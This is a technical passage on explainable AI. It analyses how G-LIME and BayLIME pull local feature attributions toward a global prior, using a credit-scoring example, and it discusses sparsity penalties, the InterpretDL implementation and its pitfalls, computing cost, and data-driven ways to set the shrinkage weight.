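
These rows, however, summarise explanations for other applicants, not results from running the model on copies of the new application. Setting λ = 50 means assuming that the dataset average is as informative about this applicant as 50 units of data on the applicant. The posterior distribution does not show whether that assumption is wrong. For a given α, its precision in the one-feature case is λ_B + αs, which does not depend on μ or b. BayLIME would therefore assign the same precision to the score of 0.175, a compromise between 0.10 and 0.40, as to a score for which the prior and the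 samples agreed.

### How the samples change the weight on μ

Zhao and colleagues argue that the pull makes attributions less sensitive to the random seed and the kernel width ν, because μ depends on neither. That is true of the seed once the bank has stored μ, but less clearly true of ν. When the bank builds μ from earlier LIME attributions, μ depends on the kernel width used for them, and the width chosen for the new attribution affects ω through s. A narrower kernel gives the copies less weight, which lowers s and raises the share of μ.

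In an extreme case, the attribution becomes a copy of the global vector, μ. Tan and colleagues explain LIME's near-zero scores by its tiny sample weights. With an objective that pulls toward μ, the same weights would make the scores approach μ instead of zero. This is harder to notice than near-zero scores because μ looks like a reasonable explanation.

More perturbation samples can also make repeated runs agree less. If the variance of the fresh estimate is proportional to 1/s, the variance of β̂ is proportional to

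(1/s) × (s/(s + λ))² = s/(s + λ)²

The variation between runs is zero with no data, rises until the samples and the global vector have equal weight (s = λ), and then falls. Runs agree at very small n because they all return roughly μ, and at very large n because the samples lead them all to roughly the same estimate. Zhao and colleagues observed a similar dip in agreement between BayLIME's rankings. High agreement at a small n is therefore not evidence that n is large enough.

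### A separate pull for each feature

A single λ pulls every score equally hard, although some features have much the same effect on everyone and others do not. Langseth and colleagues use a more general penalty,

λ(β − μ)ᵀP(β − μ)

where P is a matrix. If P is the identity, this is the penalty used so far. If P has the values 1/σⱼ² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, feature j gets a pull of λ/σⱼ². In their experiments, σⱼ is the spread of 50 answers from a language model about coefficient j. The bank could instead use the spread of feature j's local attributions over past applicants. The penalty would then hold a score close to μⱼ when past applicants had similar scores, and leave it mostly to the samples when they did not.

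P can also encode relations between features, for instance that applicants with a high score for income tend to have a low score for savings. This requires estimating a full covariance matrix, which has 210 distinct entries for 20 features.

Estimated spreads close to zero cause problems. To avoid dividing by zero, Langseth and colleagues add 10⁻⁸ to each variance, which gives a feature with no spread a pull of λ × 10⁸ and in effect fixes its coefficient at the target. One language model gave identical answers for four of the eleven features in a dataset of Boston house prices, so their estimated spreads were zero. A bank could have the same problem with rare features. If no past applicant had a recent default, and that feature's attribution was therefore zero for all of them, both μⱼ and σⱼ would be zero. The first applicant with a default would then get a score of zero for it, however large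 its effect on the model's output.

### Adding a preference for short explanations

The squared penalty almost never makes a score exactly zero, so an explanation of a photograph with 100 superpixels usually has 100 nonzero scores. Adding LIME's ridge penalty to the pull toward μ would not shorten the explanation. *Transfer Learning via ℓ₁ Regularization* (Takada and Fujisawa, 2020) includes an identity showing that a squared pull toward zero and a squared pull toward μ combine into a single squared pull toward a point between them. For example, equal pulls toward 0 and 0.40 have the same effect as one pull of twice the strength toward 0.20.

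A penalty on absolute values does produce zeros. The Lasso uses this penalty alone, and the elastic net combines it with a ridge penalty. Li and colleagues describe G-LIME's estimator as a modified version of the elastic net. An objective of this kind, given here as an illustration of the method rather than as its exact formula, is

½ Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − βᵀzᵢ)² + ½λ‖β − μ‖² + γ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where γ is the sparsity penalty. The halves simplify the derivatives and leave the balance between the first two terms unchanged.

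For uncorrelated features, the objective splits into one problem per feature. Apart from a constant, each is

½s(β − b)² + ½λ(β − μ)² + γ|β|

Suppose first that the solution is positive. Then |β| = β, and setting the derivative to zero gives

s(β − b) + λ(β − μ) + γ = 0

β = (sb + λμ − γ) / (s + λ)

This is positive only if sb + λμ is greater than γ. By the same reasoning, a negative solution is (sb + λμ + γ)/(s + λ), and it requires sb + λμ to be less than −γ. Between these limits, moving β away from zero in either direction increases the objective, so the minimum is at zero. With u = sb + λμ, the three cases fit into one formula:

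β̂ = sign(u) × max(|u| − γ, 0) / (s + λ)

The numerator applies soft-thresholding, which moves u toward zero by γ and stops at zero. Loubes and Massart (2004), in *Discussion of "Least angle regression" by Efron et al*, note the same equivalence for ordinary regression, where soft-thresholding minimises least squares plus an absolute-value penalty when the features are uncorrelated. The global prior changes only the thresholded quantity, from sb to sb + λμ.

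When λ = 50, s = 150 and γ = 15, a feature with a fresh estimate of 0.05 drops out of the explanation if μ = 0, because u = 7.5 is below the threshold. If μ = 0.30, u = 7.5 + 15 = 22.5, and the feature stays with a score of (22.5 − 15)/200 = 0.0375.

With the same numbers and μ = 0, the method drops every feature with a fresh estimate between −0.10 and 0.10. With μ = 0.30, the interval has the same width but runs from −0.20 to 0, so any positive estimate is enough to enter the explanation, while a negative one must be twice as large as before. At μ = 0.40, a feature with a fresh estimate of exactly zero gets a score of 0.025, so it appears in this input's explanation only because it matters for other inputs.

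This asymmetry is a particular concern when μ comes from absolute scores or NormLIME, which are never negative. For example, a fresh estimate of −0.15 gives a feature a score of −0.0375 without a global prior. With μ = 0.40, u is −2.5 and the feature disappears. Conflicting signs could already weaken or reverse a score before the sparsity penalty was added. With the penalty, they can also remove the feature from the explanation, which leaves the reader no sign of a conflict.

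### Ranking features by order of entry

G-LIME does not require choosing a single value of γ. According to Li and colleagues, it uses least angle regression to compute solutions over a range of penalties, then uses those solutions to screen and rank the features.

Efron, Hastie and colleagues (2004), in *Least Angle Regression*, introduced the algorithm as a less greedy form of forward selection, the older method of adding the best remaining feature to a regression at each step. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, a paper on stabilising LIME's choice of features, set out the version that solves the Lasso. In terms of a falling γ, it works as follows:

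1. Start with γ so high that every coefficient is zero. The residual is then the whole output, apart from its mean.
2. Lower γ until one feature enters, namely the one with the highest absolute correlation with the residual.
3. Increase the size of that feature's coefficient. This explains part of the output, so the feature's correlation with the residual falls. When a second feature has an equally high correlation, it enters too.
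4. Change both coefficients together, so that their correlations with the residual stay equal, until a third feature catches up. Continue until all the features are in.
5. If a coefficient returns to zero along the way, remove its feature and recompute the direction. The feature may enter again later.

The coefficients change linearly between the points at which a feature enters or leaves, so the algorithm needs to calculate only those points. Efron and colleagues report that the whole sequence takes about as much computation as one least-squares fit with all the features.

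The algorithm needs little change to include the global prior. Zhou and colleagues multiply each row of the data by the square root of its proximity weight. Adding the d imaginary rows to the weighted data then turns the modified elastic net into a plain Lasso. If the features are uncorrelated, feature j enters the model when γ falls to |sbⱼ + λμⱼ|.

Consider again the applicant who defaulted four months ago, with fresh estimates of 0.35 for the default and 0.05 for income. Add existing debt, with a fresh estimate of 0.08 and a global score of 0.05. With s = 150 and λ = 50, the features enter at these values of γ:

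| Feature | Fresh estimate | μ | Entry when μ = 0 | Entry with global prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent default | 0.35 | 0.02 | 52.5 | 53.5 |
| Existing debt | 0.08 | 0.05 | 12.0 | 14.5 |
| Income | 0.05 | 0.20 | 7.5 | 17.5 |

The default enters first with or without the global prior, because its effect on this applicant is large enough to outweigh its low global score. The prior moves income from third place to second.

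Features can be ranked by the order in which they enter, because a feature that enters earlier survives a heavier penalty. In this example the final scores give the same ranking, so the path adds no information. The two rankings can differ when features are correlated. If two neighbouring patches both show a wolf's ear and are usually on together, the first to enter accounts for most of the effect of both, and the second may enter late. A feature with a low rank may therefore be redundant rather than unimportant.

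The order in which features enter the explanation also changes between runs. Zhou and colleagues used LIME to explain one prediction of a 500-tree random forest on breast cancer data. They repeated this 100 times, using 1,000 samples and keeping five features each time. Only three features appeared in every run, and they entered in different orders. This happens because each step compares two noisy correlations, and when they are close, new samples can change which is larger.

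Their remedy, S-LIME, tests at each step whether the leading feature is significantly ahead of the next, and draws more samples if it is not. The lead's standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, n, so a lead of one standard error at n = 1,000 would need about 2,700 samples to reach the usual 5% threshold of 1.645 standard errors. If two features have exactly the same effect, no number of samples is enough, so S-LIME needs an upper limit on n.

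A global prior breaks a tie between two features by adding the same amount, λμⱼ, to feature j's side of the comparison in every run. With λ = 50 and global scores of 0.30 and 0.10, the first feature gets a fixed lead of 10. The runs then agree more often on which feature comes first, even if the two have equal effects on this input. In that case the ranking is more stable but no more faithful, because the order reflects the dataset.

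### Penalising departures from the norm

The sparsity penalty in this objective applies to β, so it favours explanations that include few features. Applying it to β − μ instead favours explanations in which few features differ from their global scores. Transfer Lasso, which Takada and Fujisawa developed to update regression models when conditions change, combines both kinds of penalty, one on the absolute size of the coefficients and one on their absolute change from an earlier estimate.

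For one feature, with no squared pull, penalising the change means minimising

½s(β − b)² + γ|β − μ|

Substituting δ = β − μ gives soft-thresholding again, now of s(b − μ). If the fresh estimate is within γ/s of μ, the score is exactly μ. Otherwise it is the fresh estimate moved toward μ by γ/s. With s = 150 and γ = 15, that distance is 0.10, and the two penalties explain the same applicant as follows:

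| Feature | Fresh estimate | μ | Penalty on the size of β | Penalty on the size of β − μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent default | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.25 (0.23 above μ) |
| Existing debt | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 (equal to μ) |
| Income | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 (0.05 below μ) |

A penalty on β gives the explanation that the default raised the estimated risk, while a penalty on β − μ gives the explanation that the default mattered much more than usual and income slightly less. An auditor looking for unusual decisions may prefer the second explanation, which lists departures from the average. It is less suitable for the applicant, who does not know what is usual. If income were the main reason for a refusal but had its typical effect, it would not be on the list.

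The absolute-value penalty also treats unusual cases differently from the squared one. With ω = 0.25, the squared penalty removes a quarter of any departure from the global vector, which is 0.05 from a departure of 0.20 and 0.25 from a departure of 1. The absolute-value penalty in the example removes at most 0.10 from any departure, so it reduces departures of 0.10 or less to zero and leaves large ones almost unchanged. This can make it the safer choice for an applicant whose case really is exceptional.

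Transfer Lasso can divide its penalty between β and β − μ. Each score then tends to settle at zero or at μ, which separates features that the explanation omits, features with their usual effect, and features whose effect differs from the usual one. If it divides the penalty equally and the features are uncorrelated, a fresh estimate between zero and μ doesn't change, because moving it closer to one target moves it equally far from the other. The default, with a fresh estimate of 0.10 and a global score of 0.40, would stay at 0.10, whereas the squared pull gave 0.175. The estimate would also keep all its sampling noise, so the method would not make this applicant's score any steadier between runs.

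## How does G-LIME run in practice, and what does it cost?

The objectives above take μ as given, but computing μ is most of the work. G-LIME's developers provide code for the method in *InterpretDL* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), a library of explanation algorithms for PaddlePaddle, Baidu's framework for building neural networks. The method appears there as GLIME, but it is unrelated to the GLIME of Tan, Tian and Li.

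### From 2,000 photographs to one explanation

InterpretDL's tutorial explains the predictions of ResNet-101, an image network with 101 layers that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Its example is a photograph of a fish, to which the network gives a probability of 0.49 for "tench", 0.30 for "coho salmon" and less than 0.04 for any other class. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Explain a reference set with plain LIME.** The tutorial takes 2,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set and draws 3,000 perturbation samples for each. It fits a surrogate for each of the five most likely classes. This requires no extra runs of the network, because each run returns the probabilities of all the classes. The library stores each photograph with its superpixels and their scores.
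2. **Aggregate the scores.** The library groups similar-looking superpixels and averages the size of their scores, using either NormLIME or the mean absolute value.
3. **Store the averages by class.** The resulting file lists, for each class, the average importance of each kind of patch.
4. **Look up the prior.** For a new photograph, the library finds the most likely class, assigns each superpixel to a group and reads the stored value for that class and group. These values form μ for this photograph.
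5. **Fit the surrogate.** The library draws 500 perturbation samples, runs the network on each and fits the linear model with a penalty for departing from μ. The tutorial sets the strength of the penalty, which the library calls the regularisation force, to 2.0.

The tutorial runs plain LIME and G-LIME five times each on the fish photograph, with 500 samples per run. It reports that the prior greatly reduces the randomness but leaves some noise, a judgement made by eye on one photograph. It does not include a control with the same force and a prior of zeros, so the pictures do not show how much of the improvement came from the values in μ.

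### Settings that can go wrong without an error message

InterpretDL's code for G-LIME turns the prior off by default. A user who loads the global vector must also set the prior method to "ridge", or the code ignores the vector without a warning.

The code also mishandles requests to explain several classes at once. It lists the requested classes from least to most likely, looks up the prior for the first, and uses that prior for all of them. If a user asked for the top five classes of the fish photograph, the code would pull the explanation of "tench" toward the typical importances for "eel", which has a probability of 0.025. This does not happen with the default of one class.

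The code also computes superpixels only if none are in memory and does not clear them afterwards. If a user explains a second photograph with the same explainer object, the library looks up the prior using the first photograph's superpixel outlines. Users can avoid this by creating a new object for each photograph or by clearing the stored superpixels, as InterpretDL's NormLIME code does.

The function that builds the vector accepts any name for the aggregation rule and averages the squared scores if the name isn't a supported one. A user who types "average" instead of "avg" turns scores of 0.20 into a target of 0.04.

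### Differences between the paper and the library

The library's G-LIME class offers only a ridge version of the prior, not the elastic-net version that Li and colleagues describe. It has no sparsity penalty γ and no order of entry, so users must rank superpixels by the size of their scores. The paper's results for the full method may not apply to the library's explanations. To get the sparse version, a user could add one imaginary row per feature to the perturbation data, as described earlier, and pass the extended data to an ordinary Lasso program.

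The library also treats negative scores differently in images and text. Strong evidence against a class raises an image patch's importance for that class, but it doesn't affect a word's importance because the library drops negative scores for words. Suppose a feature scores 0.2 in one input and −0.4 in another, and the absolute scores in each explanation sum to 1. If the feature is a patch, its NormLIME contributions are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. If it is a word, only the first contribution counts, so the result is 0.04.

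This difference matters only to users who build the text version themselves. InterpretDL's *Index* lists LIME and NormLIME for both images and text, but G-LIME only for images. The tutorial states that G-LIME also applies to text, but a user would have to take the vector from the text version of NormLIME and write the lookup and the penalised fit.

### The cost of the global vector

Running the network takes up most of the computing time. The reference set requires 2,000 × 3,000 = 6 million runs. In the tutorial's logs, one graphics processor completes about 140 runs per second, with or without the prior, so the reference set would take about 12 hours. This estimate excludes the further runs needed for the deletion and insertion scores, which the tutorial's script also computes.

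At that speed, an explanation takes about 21 seconds with 3,000 samples and under 4 seconds with 500. If 500 samples with the prior are as good as 3,000 without it, each new explanation saves 2,500 runs, and the vector pays for itself after

6,000,000 / 2,500 = 2,400 explanations

The result depends heavily on how many samples the prior really replaces:

| Samples plain LIME would need to match G-LIME with 500 | Runs saved per explanation | Explanations needed to recover the cost |
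|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 12,000 |
| 600 | 100 | 60,000 |
| 500 | 0 | Never |

Which row applies has to be tested, and the answer may differ between models and datasets. The tutorial does not settle it, because it compares G-LIME at 500 samples with LIME at 500, not at 3,000. The 1,000-sample row matches InterpretDL's default for plain LIME, so users who are content with that default would save much less by switching to G-LIME.

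Cutting the samples from 3,000 to 500 multiplies the variance between runs by about six. In the one-feature formula, the prior multiplies it by (1 − ω)², where ω is the weight on μ. In the best case, where the two effects cancel, (1 − ω)² must equal 1/6, so ω ≈ 0.59 and more than half of each score would come from the dataset.

For the applicant who defaulted four months ago, that weight would lower the default's local score from 0.35 to 0.15 and raise income's from 0.05 to 0.14. The scores would vary as little between runs as with 3,000 samples, but the two features would appear almost equally important.

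It is unclear whether a force of 2.0 produces a weight close to that. If the force is the λ of the earlier formulas and a typical sample has a weight of 0.5, then s is about 125 for 500 samples, and ω is 2/127, or less than 2%. An ω that small would hardly change the scatter between runs. With the tiny sample weights that Tan and colleagues describe, the same force could make the explanation almost a copy of μ. It is therefore worth calculating s for the kernel in use before adopting the tutorial's value.

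### Classes with few reference explanations

The prior for a photograph can be no better than the reference explanations for its class. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs for each of 1,000 classes. If a user draws 2,000 of these photographs at random, about 130 classes will not appear. Explaining five classes per photograph fills most of these gaps, but then the fish photograph, for instance, also adds to the stored importances for "eel" and "dugong". If a class has no photographs of its own, its prior reflects only what makes other objects look slightly like it.

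Even a class with several explanations may have no value for some kinds of patch. If every reference photograph of a tench shows an angler holding the fish, the file may have no "tench" value for gravel or weeds. Replacing a missing value with zero would pull that patch toward zero, as in ordinary LIME, while its neighbours are pulled toward positive numbers. This would bias the explanation toward the kinds of patch that appear in the reference photographs.

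The warning about missing classes in the library's NormLIME code catches only some of these gaps. The code compares the number of classes that have results with the highest class number among them, so it prints the warning if 870 classes have results and the highest number is 999. It counts a class with a single explanation as covered. It also misses absent classes numbered above the highest one found, so results for classes 0 to 899 would produce no warning even though the last 100 classes are absent.

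G-LIME's own aggregation function, which the tutorial uses, makes no such check. The file it saves also omits the number of scores behind each average, so users can't tell a value based on one patch from a value based on a hundred. The text version of NormLIME saves this number. Users of the image version can count the scores themselves before averaging, then weaken or turn off the prior for poorly covered classes.

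A larger reference set gives better coverage but takes longer to produce a net saving in computation. Using all 50,000 validation photographs at 3,000 samples each would take 150 million runs, or about 12 days at the tutorial's speed. Even if each later explanation saved 2,500 runs, it would take 60,000 explanations to offset that. Choosing photographs by their predicted class, and adding more only for classes that have few, takes less computation.

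### When to recompute the vector

According to the tutorial, one advantage of a global explanation is that it only has to be computed once. This is true for one model on one dataset, but if either changes, some or all of the work has to be done again.

After retraining, the old local attributions describe the previous model, even if the new one is equally accurate, so the user must repeat all 6 million runs. Keeping the old vector μ would also hide part of the effect of retraining. For example, if retraining the bank's model reduces the effect of a recent default on an applicant's estimated risk by 0.20, and the old μ has a weight of 0.25, the attribution falls by only 0.15. An auditor who compared explanations from before and after retraining would underestimate the change.

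A shift in the data takes less work to handle. The model is the same, so its old attributions are still valid for the old inputs, but those inputs no longer represent the cases the bank sees. The bank can remove some of them, explain recent applicants in their place and average the attributions again. This doesn't work if the bank also recalculates the quartiles that divide its columns into bins, because "income in the lowest bin" then refers to a different range and the old scores no longer match the new features.

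The user can change the aggregation rule or the groups of similar patches without rerunning the explained network, provided they have kept the results of the first step. The groups may need checking even if nobody has changed them. For example, the tutorial's output includes a warning that its file of group centres came from an older version of scikit-learn, a machine-learning package, and might give invalid results.

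| Change | What to redo | Network runs with the tutorial's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | All reference explanations, then the averages | 6,000,000 |
| Data shift, with a quarter of the reference set replaced | The new reference explanations, then the averages | 1,500,000 |
| New aggregation rule or new patch groups | The averages only | 0 |

The library cannot detect an outdated vector because the file stores class numbers, group numbers and averages, but not the model or dataset they came from. InterpretDL's developers offer ready-made vectors for ResNet-101, and the code would accept them for any other network. If that network numbered its classes differently, the user would get the prior of an unrelated class. Users should therefore record the model version, reference set, sample count and aggregation rule alongside the file.

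A small test can show whether a full recomputation is urgent. After retraining, the user can explain 100 of the reference photographs again with 3,000 samples each, which takes about 36 minutes at the tutorial's speed, and compare the new scores with the stored ones. The vector is out of date if the difference is larger than that between two LIME runs on the same model. With only 100 photographs, the test would miss changes confined to a few of the 1,000 classes.

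Whether the method saves computing also depends on how often the model changes. Suppose a bank retrained its model every month and each new vector took as much computing as the tutorial's. Even if the prior replaced 2,500 samples per explanation, the bank would have to explain at least 80 decisions a day to make up for that computing before the next retraining.

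## How strong should the pull be?

The right strength depends on how noisy a fresh estimate is and on how much the true scores differ between inputs. Neither the λ of 50 in the examples above nor the force of 2.0 in InterpretDL's tutorial came from measuring these quantities.

### The best weight for one feature

Take one feature and an applicant whose true score is β. The fresh estimate b differs from β by sampling noise, which has a mean of zero and a variance of v. Since the penalised attribution is (1 − ω)b + ωμ, its error is

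ω(μ − β) + (1 − ω)(b − β)

Now square this and average over many runs. The cross term vanishes because the noise averages to zero. Averaging over applicants then turns (μ − β)² into the heterogeneity τ², which leaves

average squared error = ω²τ² + (1 − ω)²v

The first term is the cost of treating everyone as typical, and it grows with ω. The second is the remaining noise, and it falls with ω. The derivative is 2ωτ² − 2(1 − ω)v, which is zero at

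ω = v / (v + τ²)

At this weight the error is vτ²/(v + τ²), which is smaller than both v and τ².

Suppose v = 0.04 and τ² = 0.01. A single run then typically misses the true score by 0.2, while true scores typically lie 0.1 from the average. The best weight is 0.8, and it cuts the error from 0.04 to 0.008. If the bank takes sixteen times as many samples, v falls to 0.0025 and the best weight to 0.2:

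| Weight on μ | Error at v = 0.04 | Error at v = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pull) | 0.040 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.0020 |
| 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.0065 |
| 1 (μ alone) | 0.010 | 0.0100 |

If the bank kept the weight at 0.8 after drawing the extra samples, its error would be 2.6 times the error with no pull. The pull should therefore weaken as the number of queries grows.

A fixed λ produces this fading automatically. Since v is roughly c/s for some constant c, setting λ/(λ + s) equal to v/(v + τ²) gives λ = c/τ², which does not depend on s. If each sample adds 0.25 to s, as for a superpixel, 50 samples give s = 12.5 and 800 give s = 200. With λ = 50, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, matching the table. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) makes the corresponding point about ordinary LIME, whose ridge penalty loses its effect when there are many samples because it does not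 grow with their number. If a program averages the squared errors instead of adding them up, λ must be divided by n to preserve the fading.

The calculation assumes that b is correct on average, which may be false. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compares LIME with two methods that enforce a constraint LIME's surrogate violates. On all four benchmarks, these methods had lower error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000. On two, LIME's error was no lower at 100,000 samples than at 500. More queries do not remove this kind of error, and a pull toward an average of LIME attributions probably won't either, because the average is likely to contain the same error.

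### Letting the data set the weight

The bank knows neither v nor τ², but it can estimate the best weight from its data. The classic method is the James–Stein estimator of 1961. Hausser and Strimmer (2008), in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator, with application to nonlinear gene association networks*, describe the original problem: estimate p unknown means from a single observation of each, where every observation xₖ has a noise variance of 1. The James–Stein estimator multiplies each observation by

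1 − (p − 2)/Σₖ xₖ²

If p is at least 3, its expected total squared error is lower than that of the raw observations, whatever the true means are.

Hausser and Strimmer also give a general recipe for other targets. For an unbiased estimate and a fixed target, it becomes, in the notation used here,

ω = Σⱼ vⱼ / Σⱼ (bⱼ − μⱼ)²

with a maximum of 1. The ratio works because the squared gap between b and μ contains both noise and real difference, so on average it equals v + τ².

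The applicant who defaulted four months ago has fresh estimates of 0.35 for the default, 0.08 for debt and 0.05 for income. The global scores are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20, so the squared gaps sum to 0.132. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.08, the variances sum to 0.019 and ω is about 0.15. Another applicant has fresh estimates of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.28. These squared gaps sum to only 0.012, less than the 0.019 expected from noise alone, so ω reaches its maximum and the attribution becomes μ. The recipe therefore pulls less on an applicant who looks unusual. With three features, however, the estimate of ω is very noisy. It is more dependable for a photograph with 100 superpixels, provided a single weight suits them all.

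The James–Stein guarantee covers the total error, not the error of each score. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) estimated many separate averages in a dataset of Amazon reviews, each from a small labelled sample, and shrank them toward a language model's predictions. The labelled samples alone had a mean squared error of 0.0243, and the less accurate of two language models had an error of 0.0413. Shrinking toward that model's predictions reduced the error to 0.0160, close to the 0.0153 given by the formula vτ²/(v + τ²). A target can therefore reduce the total error even when it is less accurate than the data. However, only 56% of the individual averages became more accurate.

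Chen, Owen and Shi (2013), in *Data enriched linear regression*, studied a closely related problem at Google, which had a small, carefully sampled panel of consumers and a larger panel of volunteers. They fitted a regression to the small panel while penalising differences from the large one. For normally distributed responses, they proved that using only the small dataset is never optimal if the regression has at least five coefficients and ten error degrees of freedom (observations minus coefficients). This holds however biased the large dataset is, though the gain shrinks as the bias grows. But when they simulated estimating a single mean, ignoring the second dataset was better if its bias was large. A user who cares about one particular feature is closer to the single-mean case.

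### Measuring noise and heterogeneity

Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from many related cases instead of assuming it. The bank could apply this idea to attributions as follows:

1. Choose a reference set of, say, 200 applicants, and explain each of them five times with different seeds. Use the same kernel and number of samples as for later explanations.
2. For each feature, compute the variance of the five scores for each applicant. The average of these variances over applicants estimates v.
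3. Average each applicant's five scores, and compute the variance of these averages across applicants. This estimates τ² + v/5, because some noise remains in an average of five runs.
4. Subtract v/5. If the result is negative, set τ² to zero.

If v is 0.04 and the variance across applicants is 0.018, then τ² = 0.018 − 0.008 = 0.01 and the best weight is 0.8. With one run per applicant, the scores would have a variance of 0.05. Treating all of it as heterogeneity, without subtracting the noise, would give a weight of 0.04/0.09, or 0.44, and leave much of the noise in place. The same correction applies when a user sets a separate pull for each feature from the spread of past attributions.

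If μ comes from absolute scores or NormLIME, the formula should use the average squared distance between the true scores and μ, not their variance around the mean. This distance includes any error in the sign or scale of μ.

These measurements need not require more queries. InterpretDL's tutorial already takes 3,000 samples for each reference photograph. A user who saved the network's outputs could split them into six batches of 500 and fit a surrogate to each, giving six independent runs at the sample size used for the later explanations.

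No published attribution method appears to estimate both variances and use them to set the pull. *RoSHAP* (2026) comes close to estimating the noise variance. It proposes resampling a labelled dataset many times, recomputing the attributions and summarising each feature's distribution by its median and standard deviation. But this spread reflects changes in the dataset as well as new perturbation samples for one input, and the method uses it to build a more stable importance measure rather than to set a pull. Bayesian surrogates can also estimate v. In the version that *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) describes, a single run gives both the scores and their covariance matrix. Neither approach measures how much true scores differ between inputs.

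### BayLIME's three options

BayLIME comes nearest to choosing the pull automatically. Zhao and colleagues offer three ways to set the prior's mean μ, its precision λ_B and the output precision α:

| Option | Prior mean μ | Prior precision λ_B | Output precision α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-informative | Zero | Fitted | Fitted |
| Partly informative | Supplied by the user | Supplied by the user | Fitted |
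| Fully informative | Supplied by the user | Supplied by the user | Supplied by the user |

"Fitted" means the program starts from an initial guess and updates it until the marginal likelihood stops rising. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the observed outputs, averaged over every attribution the prior allows. The fully informative option has nothing left to tune, so the program just evaluates the closed form.

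BayLIME's partly informative option can reproduce the best average weight. In the one-feature case, v is 1/(αs), and the prior variance should equal the heterogeneity τ², so λ_B should be 1/τ². BayLIME's weight on μ, λ_B/(λ_B + αs), then equals v/(v + τ²). BayLIME fits α, so the user has to supply only τ².

When μ is the average of earlier explanations of similar inputs, Zhao and colleagues set λ_B according to the number of those inputs rather than τ². That number indicates how precisely the average is known, not how well it describes a new case. If τ² is 0.01, λ_B should be about 100 whether the average covers 200 applicants or 2,000. Using the count would make λ_B 200 or 2,000 instead, so collecting more reference explanations would make the pull too strong.

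They use another rule when the prior comes from Grad-CAM, a method that builds a heat map from gradients inside the network. The rule multiplies the number of feature maps in the network's last convolutional layer by the ratio of the layer's width to the image's. For InceptionV3, with 2,048 maps of 8 × 8 and an input of 299 × 299, this gives 2,048 × 8/299 = 54.8. For ResNet-50 it gives 64. Because the rule depends on the layer's size, which doesn't measure the heat map's accuracy, it gives Grad-CAM a stronger prior on ResNet-50, even though Zhao and colleagues found that Grad-CAM performed noticeably worse on that network.

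None of the three options combines a non-zero μ with a fitted λ_B, which would let the samples determine how far to trust the global vector. A user can get this combination through the change of variable described earlier, by running the non-informative option on the residuals and adding μ back. The program then fits λ_B to the sizes of this input's departures from μ. Like the James–Stein recipe, this should work better with many features than with few.

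The same change of variable may also be necessary in existing software. visualime's *BayLIME extension* provides the partly and fully informative options as versions of scikit-learn's Bayesian ridge regression, with one or both precisions held fixed. Its documentation lists no setting for the prior mean, and the underlying regression shrinks toward zero. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tested BayLIME with its default zero-centred prior to keep the comparison fair and general, so its BayLIME results provide no evidence about pulling toward a global vector.

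### Choosing λ by held-out error

Users can also choose λ by cross-validation. They divide the perturbation samples into five parts, fit the surrogate to four of them with each candidate λ, and predict the model's outputs on the fifth. After repeating this for each part, they choose the λ with the lowest weighted squared error. This requires no further runs of the model, because the outputs already exist. With 20 candidates, it takes 100 small regressions.

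Chen and colleagues also recommend holding out data only from the small sample in their panels, because it represents the population of interest. To save computation, they prefer AICc, which adds a penalty for flexibility to the error on the fitting data. The penalty depends on the effective number of free coefficients. When the target is fixed and the features are uncorrelated, each feature counts as 1 − ω coefficients, where ω is the weight on μ, so 20 features with ω = 0.25 count as 15.

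Both criteria measure how well the surrogate predicts the model's outputs. When features are correlated, a surrogate can predict well even if its attribution is wrong. In the earlier example of two patches that were always on or off together, the samples determined only their joint effect of 0.60. Scores of 0.40 and 0.20 predict every held-out output exactly as well as 0.20 and 0.40, so the held-out error cannot show whether μ divides the effect correctly. The held-out samples also come from the same sampling scheme as the others. If that scheme produces unrealistic inputs, a low error shows only that the surrogate predicts the model's behaviour on those inputs.

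Selecting λ separately in each run can also make the attribution more sensitive to the random seed. Suppose λ is 0.2 in one run and 0.6 in another. Even if both runs gave the default a fresh estimate of 0.35, its final score would be 0.28 in the first and 0.15 in the second. We can avoid this by adding up the held-out errors of many reference inputs and choosing one λ for all of them.

A different criterion estimates the error of the scores themselves. For one feature and N reference inputs with fresh estimates bᵢ, it is

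(1/N) Σᵢ [(1 − 2ω)v + ω²(bᵢ − μ)²]

Since (bᵢ − μ)² averages v + τ², the expression averages ω²τ² + (1 − ω)²v, the error derived at the start. Computing it requires v but not the true scores. Li and Ignatiadis tune their method with a more general version, which also allows the noise to differ between cases and to be correlated with the target. They prove that with enough cases, the result is on average at least as accurate as either the data or the target alone. For attributions, the formula still treats LIME's long-run answer as the truth. It also minimises the average error over inputs, so the error for an unusual input can still be large.

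### When the kernel sets the pull

All these methods assume that the samples contain usable information, which depends on the kernel width. In a simulation in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), narrower kernels recovered the local structure more clearly. But narrowing the kernel also lowers the samples' weights, and *Green LIME* (2025) notes that many LIME samples already have weights barely above zero.

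GLIME (Tan, Tian and Li) shows how severe this can be with 20 superpixels, 1,000 samples and a width of 0.25 with Euclidean distance. Only copies with at most one superpixel off have a weight above about 10⁻¹⁴. The probability of drawing such a copy is 21/2²⁰, or about 2 in 100,000, so a run of 1,000 samples has a 2% chance of containing one. In the other 98% of runs, a penalty with λ = 1 determines the scores almost entirely.

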